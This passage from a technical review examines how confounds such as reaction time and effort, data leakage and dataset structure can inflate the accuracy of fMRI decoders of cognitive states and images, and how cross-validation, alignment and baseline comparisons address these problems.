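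In their reply, *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) removed the effect of reaction time from their own data in two ways and found that it had a negligible influence on how well they could decode rules. They accepted that decoding is more sensitive but less specific, because it responds to any difference between conditions, whatever the cause. But they did not think this was a reason to return to less sensitive methods. Their results show that reaction time does not explain every successful decoding of rules, though it could still explain a particular result if nobody has checked.

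Such checks used to be rare. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, only 9% of which had explicitly modelled reaction time. Yet Nakuci (2024), who divided the cortex into 200 regions and analysed 50 people separately, found that activity patterns across the cortex could predict how fast a person responded on a given trial. One likely reason is that the BOLD response often grows with the time spent on a task, as *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* points out. Two conditions can therefore produce different activity only because people take longer over one of them.

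One way to test a suspected confound is to try to decode it. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to decode whether people were thinking about themselves or someone else, with 63.14% accuracy. People responded more slowly when thinking about themselves, so the researchers also tried to distinguish blocks with short reaction times from blocks with long ones. Accuracy was 51.71%, not significantly above 50%. Slower responses are therefore unlikely to explain the original result.

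Another solution is to put the sign-free difference into the group analysis. *Neural representations for multi-context visuomotor adaptation* did this for two kinds of movement task that people performed unequally well. In simplified form, the model for person $i$ is

$$\text{accuracy}_i - 50\% = a + b\,|d_i| + e_i,$$

where $|d_i|$ is the absolute difference in performance between the conditions and $e_i$ is random error. The test asks whether $a$ is above zero, that is, whether the decoder would beat chance for a person who performed equally well in both. This works only if the differences vary in size between people, and the answer is an extrapolation if nobody had a difference near zero.

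Controlling for reaction time can also remove part of the effect being studied. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* compared trials with and without conflicting information. The conflict trials produced more activity in part of the medial frontal cortex, but the difference shrank significantly when the researchers matched trials on reaction time. Conflict may activate that region only because people spend longer on those trials. But if conflict is what slows people down, matching on reaction time selects the trials with the least conflict, which weakens the effect. The statistics are the same in both cases, so researchers need a theory of the task to decide whether reaction time is a confound or a consequence of the cognitive state.

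These difficulty effects are most serious when each person has their own decoder, which can use a difference even if its direction varies from person to person. The HCP networks learn one rule from hundreds of people, so such a difference helps them little. Both kinds of decoder can use a difference that has the same direction in nearly everyone, such as the extra effort of remembering two pictures.

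### Balancing the confound

In conventional analyses, researchers control for a confound by adding it to the model as another variable. This does not work for decoding, where the outcome is accuracy. A decoder given both reaction times and brain activity can use both, so its accuracy may rise, and researchers cannot tell from the score how much each contributed.

The cleanest alternative is to balance the confound in the design, for instance by having people answer with each hand in half the trials of each condition. But Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach* that traditional balanced designs can give misleading results when combined with cross-validation. For example, in a balanced design with four runs, people might press the left button for condition A and the right for B in runs 1 and 3, and the reverse in runs 2 and 4. If a decoder is trained on runs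 2, 3 and 4, A goes with the right button in two of the three training runs, so a decoder that detects only the button comes to label right-button trials as A. In run 1, A goes with the left button, so every answer is wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so accuracy is 0% instead of the expected 50%. Leaving out one run of each kind at a time solves the problem, because the training data are then balanced too.

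Görgen and colleagues recommend running the complete decoding analysis on the design variables, control data and simulated data as well as on the brain scans. In the example, a decoder given only the button presses would have revealed the fault before anyone was scanned. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* used a control of this type, repeating its task decoding in the primary auditory cortex, which had no role in the tasks.

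Researchers cannot set every confound in advance. For example, they learn people's reaction times only after the scan. Some then balance the data by discarding trials or people until the confound no longer correlates with the label. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) tested this method on structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The decoder predicted gender, and the confound was brain size, which alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8.

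Balancing left 117 or 131 people, depending on the type of scan. In many of the analyses the score rose, although removing a strong confound and up to 46% of the data should have lowered it. Snoek and colleagues traced the rise to which people balancing discarded. In a simulated dataset, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded cases but only 20% of those kept. They had picked this dataset from 1,000 because it showed the effect most clearly, but the decoder also did worse on the discarded people in the real scans. Balancing had removed the hard cases, so the score no longer measured how well the decoder worked on the original population.

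They extend this criticism to balancing before the data are collected. The criticism is convincing when researchers recruit unusual people, such as men with small brains and women with large ones. It does not apply to choices that the experimenter makes for every trial, such as which button means yes, because nobody is excluded. Researchers still balance data after collecting them. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) drew 100 random subsets of trials, each balanced for response direction and task rule. Averaging over many subsets makes the result depend less on any single draw, but it would not remove a bias that all the subsets share.

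### Regressing out the confound

The most common remedy is to subtract the confound's effect from the brain data. Let $X$ be a table with one row per scan and one column per voxel, and let $C$ contain a column of ones and a column with the value of the confound for each scan. Least squares estimates how strongly the confound affects each voxel, and the corrected data are what remains:

$$\hat\beta = (C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top X, \qquad X_{\text{corr}} = X - C\hat\beta.$$

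Many studies regressed confounds out of the whole dataset once, before cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues did this, accuracy in decoding gender fell significantly below chance in many cases. In simulations with no real effect, accuracy fell further as the confound correlated more strongly with the label and as the number of voxels increased. With 1,000 voxels and a confound that matched the label perfectly, accuracy was 0%.

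The reason is easiest to see when the confound is identical to the label. The correction then gives conditions A and B the same average in every voxel across the whole dataset. If the A scans in the training data happen to lie slightly above that average, the A scans in the test data must lie below it. The decoder learns that high values mean A, but the A scans in the test data have low values. Weaker confounds produce a weaker reversal, which adds up over many voxels.

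The solution is to estimate the effect from the training data alone, separately in each fold, and to apply that estimate to both parts:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{train}} = (C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1}C_{\text{train}}^\top X_{\text{train}},$$

$$X_{\text{train,corr}} = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test,corr}} = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}.$$

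The test scans no longer influence the correction, so they are not forced to compensate for the training scans. In simulations without an effect, accuracy was now at chance. On the real scans, accuracy was lower than without the correction but still above chance, which is plausible if men's and women's brains differ in more than size.

This finding reopens the dispute about rules in the prefrontal cortex. Todd and colleagues' decoding results vanished when they regressed reaction time out of the whole dataset, and Snoek and colleagues suggest that the negative bias of that method may explain why. Woolgar and colleagues instead accounted for reaction time when they estimated the brain's response to each event, and could still decode the rules in many regions. The theoretical argument of Todd and colleagues still holds, because the cancelling of differences follows from simple arithmetic, but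 their data are now weaker evidence that earlier studies had decoded reaction time.

Later work also supports fitting the regression within the training data. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* decoded sex from resting fMRI scans while controlling for brain size and age. Fitting the regression within each fold gave a better estimate of performance on new data than fitting it on the whole dataset. But the four procedures the paper tested gave mixed results when the new data came from a different source with a different distribution of confounds.

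### Traces that a deep network can still use

Snoek and colleagues note that linear regression removes only the linear effect of a confound. Suppose a voxel responds strongly when people answer very fast or very slowly and weakly when they answer at a medium pace. If reaction time $c$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the signal is $c^2$, the best-fitting line is flat because the signal is equally strong at −1 and 1. Regression then subtracts the same constant from every response, which leaves the voxel just as informative about reaction time. If one condition has mostly medium reaction times and the other has a mixture of fast and slow ones, a network can use the voxel to tell the conditions apart, even when their average reaction times are the same.

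Researchers can add curved terms to the regression. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* did so within folds when predicting personal traits from connectivity, with terms such as the square of age and the product of age and sex. But this corrects each measurement separately, whereas a deep network can combine voxels. Let $u$ be a random fluctuation with an average of zero. Two voxels have the signals

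$$x_1 = u, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} u & \text{on hard trials,} \\ -u & \text{on easy trials.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the signals of two voxels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same averages on hard and easy trials, but their product $x_1x_2$ is positive on hard trials and negative on easy ones. Regressing each voxel on difficulty would remove nothing, even with nonlinear terms, and a linear decoder could not reliably separate the trials. A network that learned to compute the product could classify every trial by difficulty. Real voxels are much noisier, but the coupling between brain regions does change with effort, and decoders based on functional connectivity use this kind of information.

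Correcting for a confound can itself leak information about it into the data, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) warn in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a measurement is always 0 or 1 and is unrelated to reaction time. In a finite sample, the estimated effect of reaction time will still rarely be exactly zero. If it is 0.01 per unit, and we ignore the constant, the correction turns a 0 into −0.01 for a reaction time of one unit and −0.02 for two units, and a 1 into 0.99 or 0.98. A flexible model can then recover the reaction time from the decimals. fMRI signals vary continuously, which hides such traces much better, but the example shows why a nonlinear decoder needs a check after the correction. Researchers can train the same type of network to predict the confound from the corrected data. The correction has failed if the network succeeds on held-out scans.

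Regression cannot separate the effect of a confound from the effect of a label when the two always occur together. In the seven-task HCP benchmark, every language scan involves speech and no other scan does, so subtracting the average effect of speech from each voxel also subtracts the average effect of understanding a story. Separating the two effects requires a different experiment, such as one in which people hear the same recording and attend either to the plot or to the speaker's voice. The face-and-scene experiment of Bressler and colleagues took this approach.

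## Whether accuracy carries over to new people, scanners and tasks

A decoder that relies on a confound still scores well if the test data contain the same confound. The confounds that a high score can rule out therefore depend on how the test data differ from the training data. Researchers can test a decoder on other scans from the same run, another run, another person, data from another laboratory, or another task that should evoke the same cognitive state.

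One way to compare these tests is to split a voxel's response into parts. For task $k$, person $i$ and run $j$,

$$x_{ijk} = m_k + u_{ik} + r_{ijk} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $m_k$ is the average response to the task across people, $u_{ik}$ is how much person $i$ differs from that average, $r_{ijk}$ is a further difference specific to one run, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that varies between scans. If the training and test scans come from the same runs, a decoder can use $m$, $u$ and $r$. On another run from the same person it can use only $m$ and $u$, and on a new person only $m$. Each part may reflect the cognitive state, a confound or both. The average $m$ also depends on the scanner and the task program, so accurate decoding in new people at the same laboratory could still have several explanations.

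| What is new in the test data | What a high score excludes | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Other scans from the same run | Memorised single scans | Similarity between neighbouring scans; anything peculiar to the run or person |
| Another run | Drift and head position peculiar to one run | The person's own habits; an order of tasks that repeats |
| Another person | Patterns peculiar to the people in training | The scanner, the schedule, and what everyone sees, hears and does |
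| Another scanner or laboratory | Noise and procedures of the original site | Pictures, sounds and responses that the task program prescribes |
| Another task for the same state | Pictures, sounds and responses of the original task | Anything else the two tasks share, such as effort |

### Leakage between training and test scans

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training or selection. A common cause is putting scans from the same run or person in both the training and test sets. The harm depends on the label. If the label is a property of the person, such as a diagnosis, the network only has to recognise the person. *The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two people and found that one person's responses to different pictures were more alike than the two people's responses to the same picture, which suggests that recognising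 a person is easy.

If the label is a task that everyone performs equally often, recognising the person does not reveal the label. But the network can still learn how that person's brain responds to each task (the $u$ in the equation), and the resulting score is then valid only for that person.

Yotsutsuji, Lei and Akama (2021), in *Evaluation of Task fMRI Decoding with Deep Learning*, measured how much the split matters. Five Korean-Chinese bilinguals looked at pictures of 20 mammals and 20 tools, with names in Korean in some runs and in Chinese in others. Each person completed six runs, which gave 1,200 trials in total. The decoders had to tell mammals from tools, so chance was 50%. Yotsutsuji and colleagues tried two simpler classifiers and two convolutional networks, and split the data by person, by run or by single trial:

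| Split | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Two-dimensional network | Three-dimensional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 51.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| By run | 61.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| By trial | 72.0% | 68.0% | 75.1% | 55.5% |

The same network on the same scans therefore scored 75%, 64% or 50%, depending only on the split. Yotsutsuji and colleagues call the 64% the "authentic" accuracy, because a split by run lets the decoder learn individual differences without exploiting the similarity of scans within a run. They write that their accuracy does not indicate how well the decoder would do in the whole population. The 64% is a fair estimate only for new runs from these five people. Only the split by person tests the decoder on someone new, and in that test no decoder was significantly better than chance.

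They distinguish "heavy" leakage, such as using the test labels to choose voxels, from "light" leakage, in which the training and test data are not quite independent. They write that researchers generally assume light leakage has a small effect, although its size is essentially unknown. If light leakage explains the 11-point difference between the network's scores for the split by run and the split by trial, its effect in their own data was not small.

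The pictures came in random order, so a scan's position in the run is little help in predicting its category. Some of those 11 points may instead arise because head position and caption language stay the same within a run, which probably makes the relation between activity and category more regular there than across runs. A decoder that learned this relation would be using real information about the pictures, but what it learned would work less well on the next run. None of the three splits tested new pictures, because the same 40 appeared in every run.

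The failure on new people is weak evidence too. Each decoder was trained on only three people, and Yotsutsuji and colleagues doubt that three are enough to represent the variety among brains. The best HCP decoders were trained on hundreds. Wang and colleagues never divided one person's scans between the training and test sets, and Lane and colleagues tested CortexMAE on 110 new people, so leakage between scans of the same person cannot explain those scores.

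### Why brains differ and how decoders adjust

Warping each scan to a template corrects much of the difference between people in brain size and folding, but not differences in functional layout, meaning which spot on the cortex does what. Huo and colleagues also list differences in how blood vessels respond to neural activity and in baseline brain activity.

Large regions such as the auditory cortex lie in roughly the same place in everyone, so a decoder that compares whole regions tolerates small mismatches between people. A decoder that relies on fine patterns is more easily disrupted. Suppose that the cortex has stripes 4 millimetres wide that alternate between responding more strongly to condition A and to condition B. If one person's stripes are shifted sideways by 4 millimetres, or two HCP voxels, relative to another's, every voxel responds more strongly to the opposite condition. A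 decoder that is nearly always right for one of these people would then misclassify almost all of the other's scans.

Functional alignment matches brains by their responses instead of their anatomy. The best-known method is hyperalignment. Several people watch the same film, and each person's data form a matrix $X_i$ with one row per moment and one column per voxel. The method looks for a rotation $R_i$ for each person that brings everybody's responses as close as possible to a common response $S$:

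$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_n,\,S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert X_iR_i-S\rVert^2,\qquad R_i^\top R_i=I.$$

A rotation mixes the voxels but preserves the distances between response patterns, so if a person's data contain no difference between conditions, a rotation cannot create one. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) describes shared-response models alongside hyperalignment. These models split the data into a common response and a separate mapping for each person.

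Functional alignment improves decoding across people. *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* compared several methods and found consistent gains across datasets. In *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment*, Thual and colleagues had a decoder rank candidate videos or pictures by how well they matched a new person's brain activity. Functional alignment halved the median rank of the correct video or picture compared with anatomical alignment. With less than 100 minutes of data from the new person, the aligned decoder also beat conventional decoders trained on that person alone.

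Classic alignment requires everyone to see the same things. *Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the pictures differ between people in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large collection of scans of eight people looking at photographs. Recent picture decoders therefore give each person a separate first layer. In MindEye2, a widely used model, this layer linearly maps the person's 13,000 to 18,000 voxels onto 4,096 numbers, and all people share the rest of the network.

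For a new person, researchers have to estimate at least 53 million weights in that layer, often from a single hour of scanning, so it can easily overfit. Li, Guo and colleagues found that MindEye2's accuracy at finding the brain response that belongs to a picture dropped by 41% after fine-tuning on a new person. With an hour of data per person, MindEye2 found the correct response 57.4% of the time, and their own training method raised this to 81.1%. In *StableMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar score by blending the new person's layer with those of earlier participants. They also passed one person's scans through several people's layers and got clearly different outputs, which confirms that the layers hold information specific to each person.

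A decoder that needs data from the new person supports a weaker claim than one that works immediately. Its success suggests that people share a relation between brain activity and content once a transformation fitted to each person has aligned their responses, not that one fixed rule holds for everybody. The data used to fit the transformation have to be separate from the test data, because otherwise information about the test would leak into the model.

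### Decoders trained on one person

Researchers can avoid differences between people by scanning a few people for many hours and training a separate decoder for each. Rastegarnia and colleagues (2023), in *Brain decoding of the Human Connectome Project tasks*, did this with six people, who completed the full set of HCP tasks more than 13 times over ten sessions. Each decoder trained on about seven hours of one person's data and then assigned single volumes to one of 21 conditions. The two best kinds of decoder, both neural networks, reached 57–67% accuracy, while support vector machines reached 54–62%.

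The best comparable group decoder was trained on more than 1,000 hours of the original HCP data and reached 76%. (CortexMAE scored far higher on 21 HCP conditions, but from 16-second clips, not single volumes.) Bellec (2023), in *Courtois NeuroMod*, puts the training data at about 3.5 million volumes for the group decoder and about 7,000 for each individual one. A few hours of data from one person therefore help a lot in decoding that person. The comparison is rough, because the six people were scanned on a different machine, which took a volume every 1.49 seconds instead of every 0.72. They had also practised the tasks many times, which may have made their responses more regular.

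Rastegarnia and colleagues trained each decoder on one person and found that it was substantially less accurate on other people. They conclude that the decoders had learned features specific to the individual. *Masked features of task states found in individual brain networks* (2023) reports a similar but milder result. Its classifiers, also trained on one person at a time, worked on new people but were significantly more accurate on the person they were trained on. This difference held across model types, tasks and even very similar conditions, and in a second dataset.

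Both studies indicate that $u$, the personal part of the response, is large, but they don't show what it consists of. It could be a personal layout of functional areas, or a habit such as tensing the jaw during arithmetic. Rastegarnia and colleagues found that their best network relied on regions relevant to each kind of task, notably the motor cortex. Scanner noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an unnecessary movement would also activate the motor cortex. Scanning the same person again, with the tasks in a new order and muscle activity recorded, would reveal more about what $u$ consists of than scanning other people.

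### Shared and individual confounds

Testing a decoder on new people can rule out confounds whose direction varies from person to person, but not those that work in the same direction in everyone. In the earlier example of two rules, half the people found rule A harder and half found rule B harder, and a decoder trained on one person was right 69% of the time. A linear decoder trained on a large group would be right 50% of the time on new people, because the differences in difficulty cancel out across the group.

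Differences in functional layout would produce the same result as differences in difficulty, because the same spot on the template can belong to different areas in different people. In that case, the activity could be exactly what the researchers want to study. A linear decoder's success on new people is therefore evidence against confounds whose direction varies from person to person, but its failure does not prove that the relation it found within each person was spurious.

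A deep network weakens the argument a little, because it can learn a different rule for each kind of person. Let voxel 1 have the value $z$, which is +1 in older people and −1 in younger people, perhaps because it lies at the edge of a ventricle that grows with age. Let $s$ be +1 in condition A and −1 in condition B, and suppose that older people find A harder and younger people B. If voxel 2 responds to effort, its signal is $zs$, and the product of the two voxels is

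$$x_1x_2 = z\cdot zs = s,$$

which identifies the condition in everyone. A linear decoder could not use this, but a network could, and it would work on new people of either age. The example requires that something in the scan reveals the direction of the confound, so it is probably rare. In a dataset of young adults such as the HCP, age would be a poor guide.

Shared confounds are a more serious problem. In the HCP, everyone hears synthetic speech during the language task and taps to the same flashing arrows during the motor task. These differences between tasks are part of $m$, the average response, so they help a decoder as much with new people as with those in the training data. Testing ten thousand more people would reduce the sampling error, but it would still be just as plausible that the decoder relies on these differences.

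Testing across people may favour such confounds. *Cortical representational geometry of diverse tasks reveals subject-specific and subject-invariant cognitive structures* (Nakai, Kubo and Nishimoto, 2025) cites earlier studies reporting that people differ less in sensory and motor areas than in the association cortex, which combines information from many sources. If so, differences in what people see, hear and do with their hands carry over to new people more easily than differences in memory or reasoning. A network trained to find what hundreds of people have in common could therefore rely more on sensory differences than a decoder trained on one person does.

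When a decoder fails on new people, functional alignment can help explain why. Researchers could estimate the alignment from scans of people watching a film, then apply the decoder again. If accuracy recovers, the problem was probably differences in brain layout, because aligning people's responses to a film would not align their difficulties with the task. If accuracy does not recover, the cause could be a personal confound, too few people in training, or a film that did not engage the relevant regions.

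### Another scanner or laboratory

Testing a decoder in a new laboratory changes the scanner, its settings, the staff and often the population. A decoder that still works there cannot depend on the noise of one machine or on local instructions. But if both laboratories run the same task program, their participants see the same pictures and press the same buttons, so the decoder could still depend on those.

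No one seems to have published a test of a deep task-state decoder that was trained in one laboratory and applied unchanged to the same tasks in another. Suitable data exist, since the six people in the study by Rastegarnia and colleagues performed the HCP tasks in a different scanner. In one of the closest recent studies, *Whole-brain Transferable Representations from Large-Scale fMRI Data*, Peng, Cheung and Su (2025) pretrained a transformer without labels on scans of 995 HCP participants, then fine-tuned it to decode several kinds of sensory and cognitive task. Pretraining improved accuracy substantially. Because fine-tuning supplies new labels, the study shows that the network's features are useful elsewhere, but not that a finished decoder would work there without further training.

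Networks built for other purposes also do worse on new data without labelled examples from it. *fMRI-LM* (2025) describes a model that predicts traits such as sex and diagnosis. On new traits and new datasets, it performed relatively poorly with no labelled examples and much better with only two. *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about what a person is seeing. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, it remained accurate on questions about actions and positions, but its overall accuracy fell, mostly because it did worse on true-or-false questions. The drop cannot be attributed to the scanner alone, because the two datasets also divided the brain into regions differently and the original model was trained on data from a single person.

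The broadest recent test comes from Khajehnejad and colleagues, who combined eight datasets of people looking at pictures or videos. Their network turns brain activity into the 512 numbers that CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, uses to describe an image. It then picks the candidate images with the most similar descriptions. In one experiment, they withheld each of seven datasets in turn, including all its people and pictures. Training on more of the other datasets raised accuracy on every withheld dataset, with relative gains of 10.9% to 92.1% (a rise from 1% to 1.9% would be a 90% gain). Each added dataset also brought more data, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity.

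Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that a network tested on pooled datasets can beat chance by recognising the dataset rather than the image. After training their network on all eight datasets, they measured how often the correct image was among its ten best guesses, out of all candidates from seven datasets together. Chance was 0.08%, which implies about 12,500 candidates. Suppose that one dataset contributed 100 of them. A network that recognised only the dataset, from the scanner's noise for instance, could pick ten of those 100 at random and be right 10% of the time, which is 125 times chance. Comparing the score with chance among candidates from the same dataset avoids this problem. A decoder of task states has the same problem if each laboratory in a pooled dataset contributes different tasks.

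Separate datasets can also share people. The eight datasets contain 93 participant entries but only 77 individuals. Anyone who withholds one dataset to test a decoder on new people has to check that none of its participants also appear in the others.

### Another task for the same cognitive state

Testing a decoder on another task comes closest to the question that interests psychologists, because it can separate the cognitive state from the pictures, sounds and movements that accompany it. The HCP working memory task allows a modest version of this test. In one memory condition, people compare each picture with the one shown two before it, and in the other they compare it with a fixed target. Both conditions use pictures of faces, places, tools and body parts, so researchers could train a decoder to distinguish the conditions with faces and tools, then test it with places and body parts.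 Success would show that the decoder's rule does not depend on how the brain responds to faces.

It would not exclude effort, since remembering the last two pictures is harder whatever they show. To test this, researchers could blur the pictures in the easier condition, which has a fixed target, until people answer as slowly and make as many errors as in the harder one. A decoder of memory should still classify the blurred trials correctly, whereas a decoder of effort would tend to confuse the two conditions.

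Failure on a new task is even harder to interpret than failure on new people, because the two tasks may not evoke the same state. For example, one "working memory" task has people repeat words, and another has them sort letters and digits. A decoder trained on the sorting task and tested on the repetition task could fail because it relied on a confound, or because it correctly detected that people weren't sorting.

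Classifiers usually use softmax, which divides all the probability among the training labels. A decoder trained on the seven HCP tasks would therefore label a crossword done in the scanner as one of those seven, possibly with high confidence. Testing a decoder on a new task requires either a label that the new task shares with a training task or a different kind of output.

### Pictures and concepts absent from training

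Decoders that reconstruct pictures predict hundreds or thousands of image features and pass them to an image generator, so in principle they could reproduce a picture unlike any in the training data. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* tested whether two well-known methods that had produced convincing reconstructions on NSD do this. Each person in that dataset supplied about 30,000 brain responses, but the pictures fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test pictures came from the same groups as the training pictures.

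The researchers tried the methods on another dataset, designed so that the training and test pictures shared no categories, and the reconstructions were much worse. When the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else, while an older method gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets. The researchers also shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroys the information about what the person saw. They still obtained plausible reconstructions when they generated five images from the shuffled data and kept the one most like the target, as one of the original studies had done.

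They then withheld one group of pictures at a time from training. For many groups, the predicted features never matched the correct group, although guessing would be right one time in 40. Yet accuracy often stayed above chance (50%) on a common measure that counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the true picture than to another picture from the test set. For example, a decoder that wrongly turns a skier into a surfer would still be counted as correct if the other picture were a pizza.

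The mathematics of linear regression explains part of the failure. A ridge regression trained on $N$ pictures with feature vectors $y_1,\dots,y_N$ predicts, for a new scan,

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i,$$

where the scan determines only the weights $m_i$. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training pictures' features. If those pictures form 40 tight groups, the predictions have little room outside what the 40 groups span. The researchers call this "output dimension collapse", and in their simulations a larger variety of training groups reduced it.

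A decoder can predict pictures outside its training set if it can recombine their parts. Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) used 400 random patterns of black or white squares on a 10 × 10 grid to train separate decoders for different parts of the visual field. Together, these decoders could reconstruct any of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns, including letters. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) explains mathematically why this works with little data. Each image feature must depend on only a small share of the brain features.

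By 2026, decoders of pictures were also working on people absent from their training data. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents a model that uses a new person's responses to 200 pictures to estimate what each voxel responds to, without changing the model's weights. It then picked the correct picture out of 907 in 22.7% of cases, where chance is about 0.1%. It could also be used on a dataset from another scanner with a weaker magnet. Huo and colleagues reconstruct pictures with no data from the new person except the responses being decoded. They cite a study of 177 people watching films, in which success on new people depended strongly on the number of people in the training data.

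These results make it unlikely that the decoders merely memorise individuals. They say less about new content. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* reports an experiment that separates the two questions. The researchers removed every picture containing a broad kind of object, such as animals, from one person's training data. They then tested the decoder on that person's responses to other pictures that contained such objects. Two of the three decoders had also learned from other people, whose data still included the animals. The score is the share of objects of the withheld kind that an object detector found in the reconstructions, averaged over twelve kinds and four people:

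| Decoder | Kind of object in the person's training data | Withheld | Withheld, with artificial scans added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser (one person) | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 (several people) | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT (several people) | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

MindEye2's score fell to 22% of its original value and Brain-IT's to 63%, so training on other people's responses to animals did not make up for the missing animal pictures. Removing the same number of pictures without animals made almost no difference, which rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause.

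The artificial scans in the last column come from an encoder, a model that predicts a person's brain activity from a picture. The researchers trained the encoder without any of that person's responses to the withheld objects. They then used it to predict the responses to the removed pictures and added these predictions to the decoder's training data. In a check with one person, this recovered 64% of the lost score, while adding the same number of artificial scans for pictures without the withheld objects recovered 2%.

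All three columns used the same real test scans. The scans must therefore have contained information about the withheld objects that the decoders had failed to extract, and choosing better training data was enough to recover much of it.

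## What deep networks add to simpler models

Researchers often choose deep networks in the hope of finding relations between brain activity and cognitive state that simpler models miss. A high score alone does not show that a network has found one, because a simpler model might score just as well. The natural comparison is a linear decoder, which predicts cognitive state from a weighted sum of voxels. If it matches the network on the same test, the network's accuracy is no evidence that the network found anything more complex. The network may still have done so, since different rules can be equally accurate.

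When a deep network decodes cognitive state more accurately than a simpler model, the difference is informative only if both models had the same input and training data. Otherwise, it may come from how researchers prepared the scans. Even in a fair comparison, higher accuracy would not show that nonlinear patterns of brain activity encode the cognitive state, because the network could be combining voxels nonlinearly to detect effort or movement.

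### Linear decoders of the HCP tasks

Simple models do well on the HCP tasks. Kirova, Kadieva and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Functional Connectivity Features for Brain State Classification*, averaged the signal of each of 379 brain regions over time, which discards the order of events. They classified 14 conditions, two from each task, so chance was about 7%. Eleven linear models were right 84% to 92% of the time, and a nonlinear support vector machine was right 90% of the time. The linear classifier they examined in detail identified 99% of the recordings of right hand or foot movements, but only 78% from the harder version of the working memory task.

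The 92% accuracy may be slightly too high for people whose recordings were not used in training. The dataset contains 8,134 recordings, 14 for each of its 581 participants. If Kirova and colleagues had kept each person's recordings together, every condition would appear equally often in the test set. The counts per condition range from 98 to 129, so some people must have contributed to both the training and test data. The bias is probably small, because each person supplied only one recording per condition.

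In Rastegarnia and colleagues' study of six people, the best networks beat support vector machines by only a few percentage points. This is real progress in prediction, but the simpler model achieves most of the same accuracy. However, each decoder had only a few hours of training data, and a network might gain more from a larger dataset.

### CortexMAE and the BRAINMARKS benchmark

The strongest evidence for deep networks comes from CortexMAE. Lane and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, together with BRAINMARKS, an open benchmark for fMRI foundation models. They pretrained CortexMAE on 2,058 hours of HCP scans from 980 people resting, performing the seven tasks or watching films. They then froze the network and trained only an attentive probe, a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each part of a 16-second clip. Freezing the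 network makes it easier to compare what different models learned in pretraining.

Lane and colleagues trained the classifier for the 21 HCP conditions on 416 people, tuned it on 88 others and tested it on another 110. The data for the 24 kinds of object came from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, with six used for training, one for tuning and one for testing.

| Model | 21 HCP conditions | 24 kinds of object |
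|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common class | 17% | 7% |
| Functional connectivity | 82.4% | 7.4% |
| BrainHarmonix-F, the best earlier fMRI model | 94.4% | 23.8% |
| MAE-st, pretrained on ordinary videos | 95.8% | 24.3% |
| CortexMAE, averages of 400 regions | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| CortexMAE, three-dimensional volumes | 96.2% | 27.7% |
| CortexMAE, flattened maps of the cortex | 98.9% | 31.0% |

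On the HCP conditions, connectivity is wrong in 17.6% of clips and CortexMAE in 1.1%, or one-sixteenth as many. Much of this gap may come from the choice of baseline. Functional connectivity describes a clip by the correlation between every pair of regions:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)(x_j(t)-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)^2\,\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar x_j)^2}}.$$

The formula subtracts each region's average over the clip, $\bar x_i$. If the motor cortex stays 1% above its usual level for the whole clip, the subtraction removes that 1%. Yet a conventional map of task activity shows this average level, and Kirova and colleagues gave their linear models only this average. The correlations are also noisy, because 400 regions form 79,800 pairs and each correlation comes from only 16 volumes.

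The connectivity-based decoder is therefore not the strongest possible linear decoder. A fairer comparison would use a linear decoder trained on the same normalised maps from the same 416 people as the network. The published BRAINMARKS results include no such decoder, so they don't show that the network's depth accounts for the 16.5-point gap.

MAE-st was trained to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos and had never processed a brain scan. Lane and colleagues fed it the flattened maps as if they were video frames and trained the same kind of classifier on its output. It was more accurate than every earlier fMRI model and came within about 3 points of CortexMAE on the HCP conditions and 7 on the objects. General video features, good input maps and a flexible classifier are therefore enough to achieve most of CortexMAE's lead over connectivity, without pretraining on brain data.

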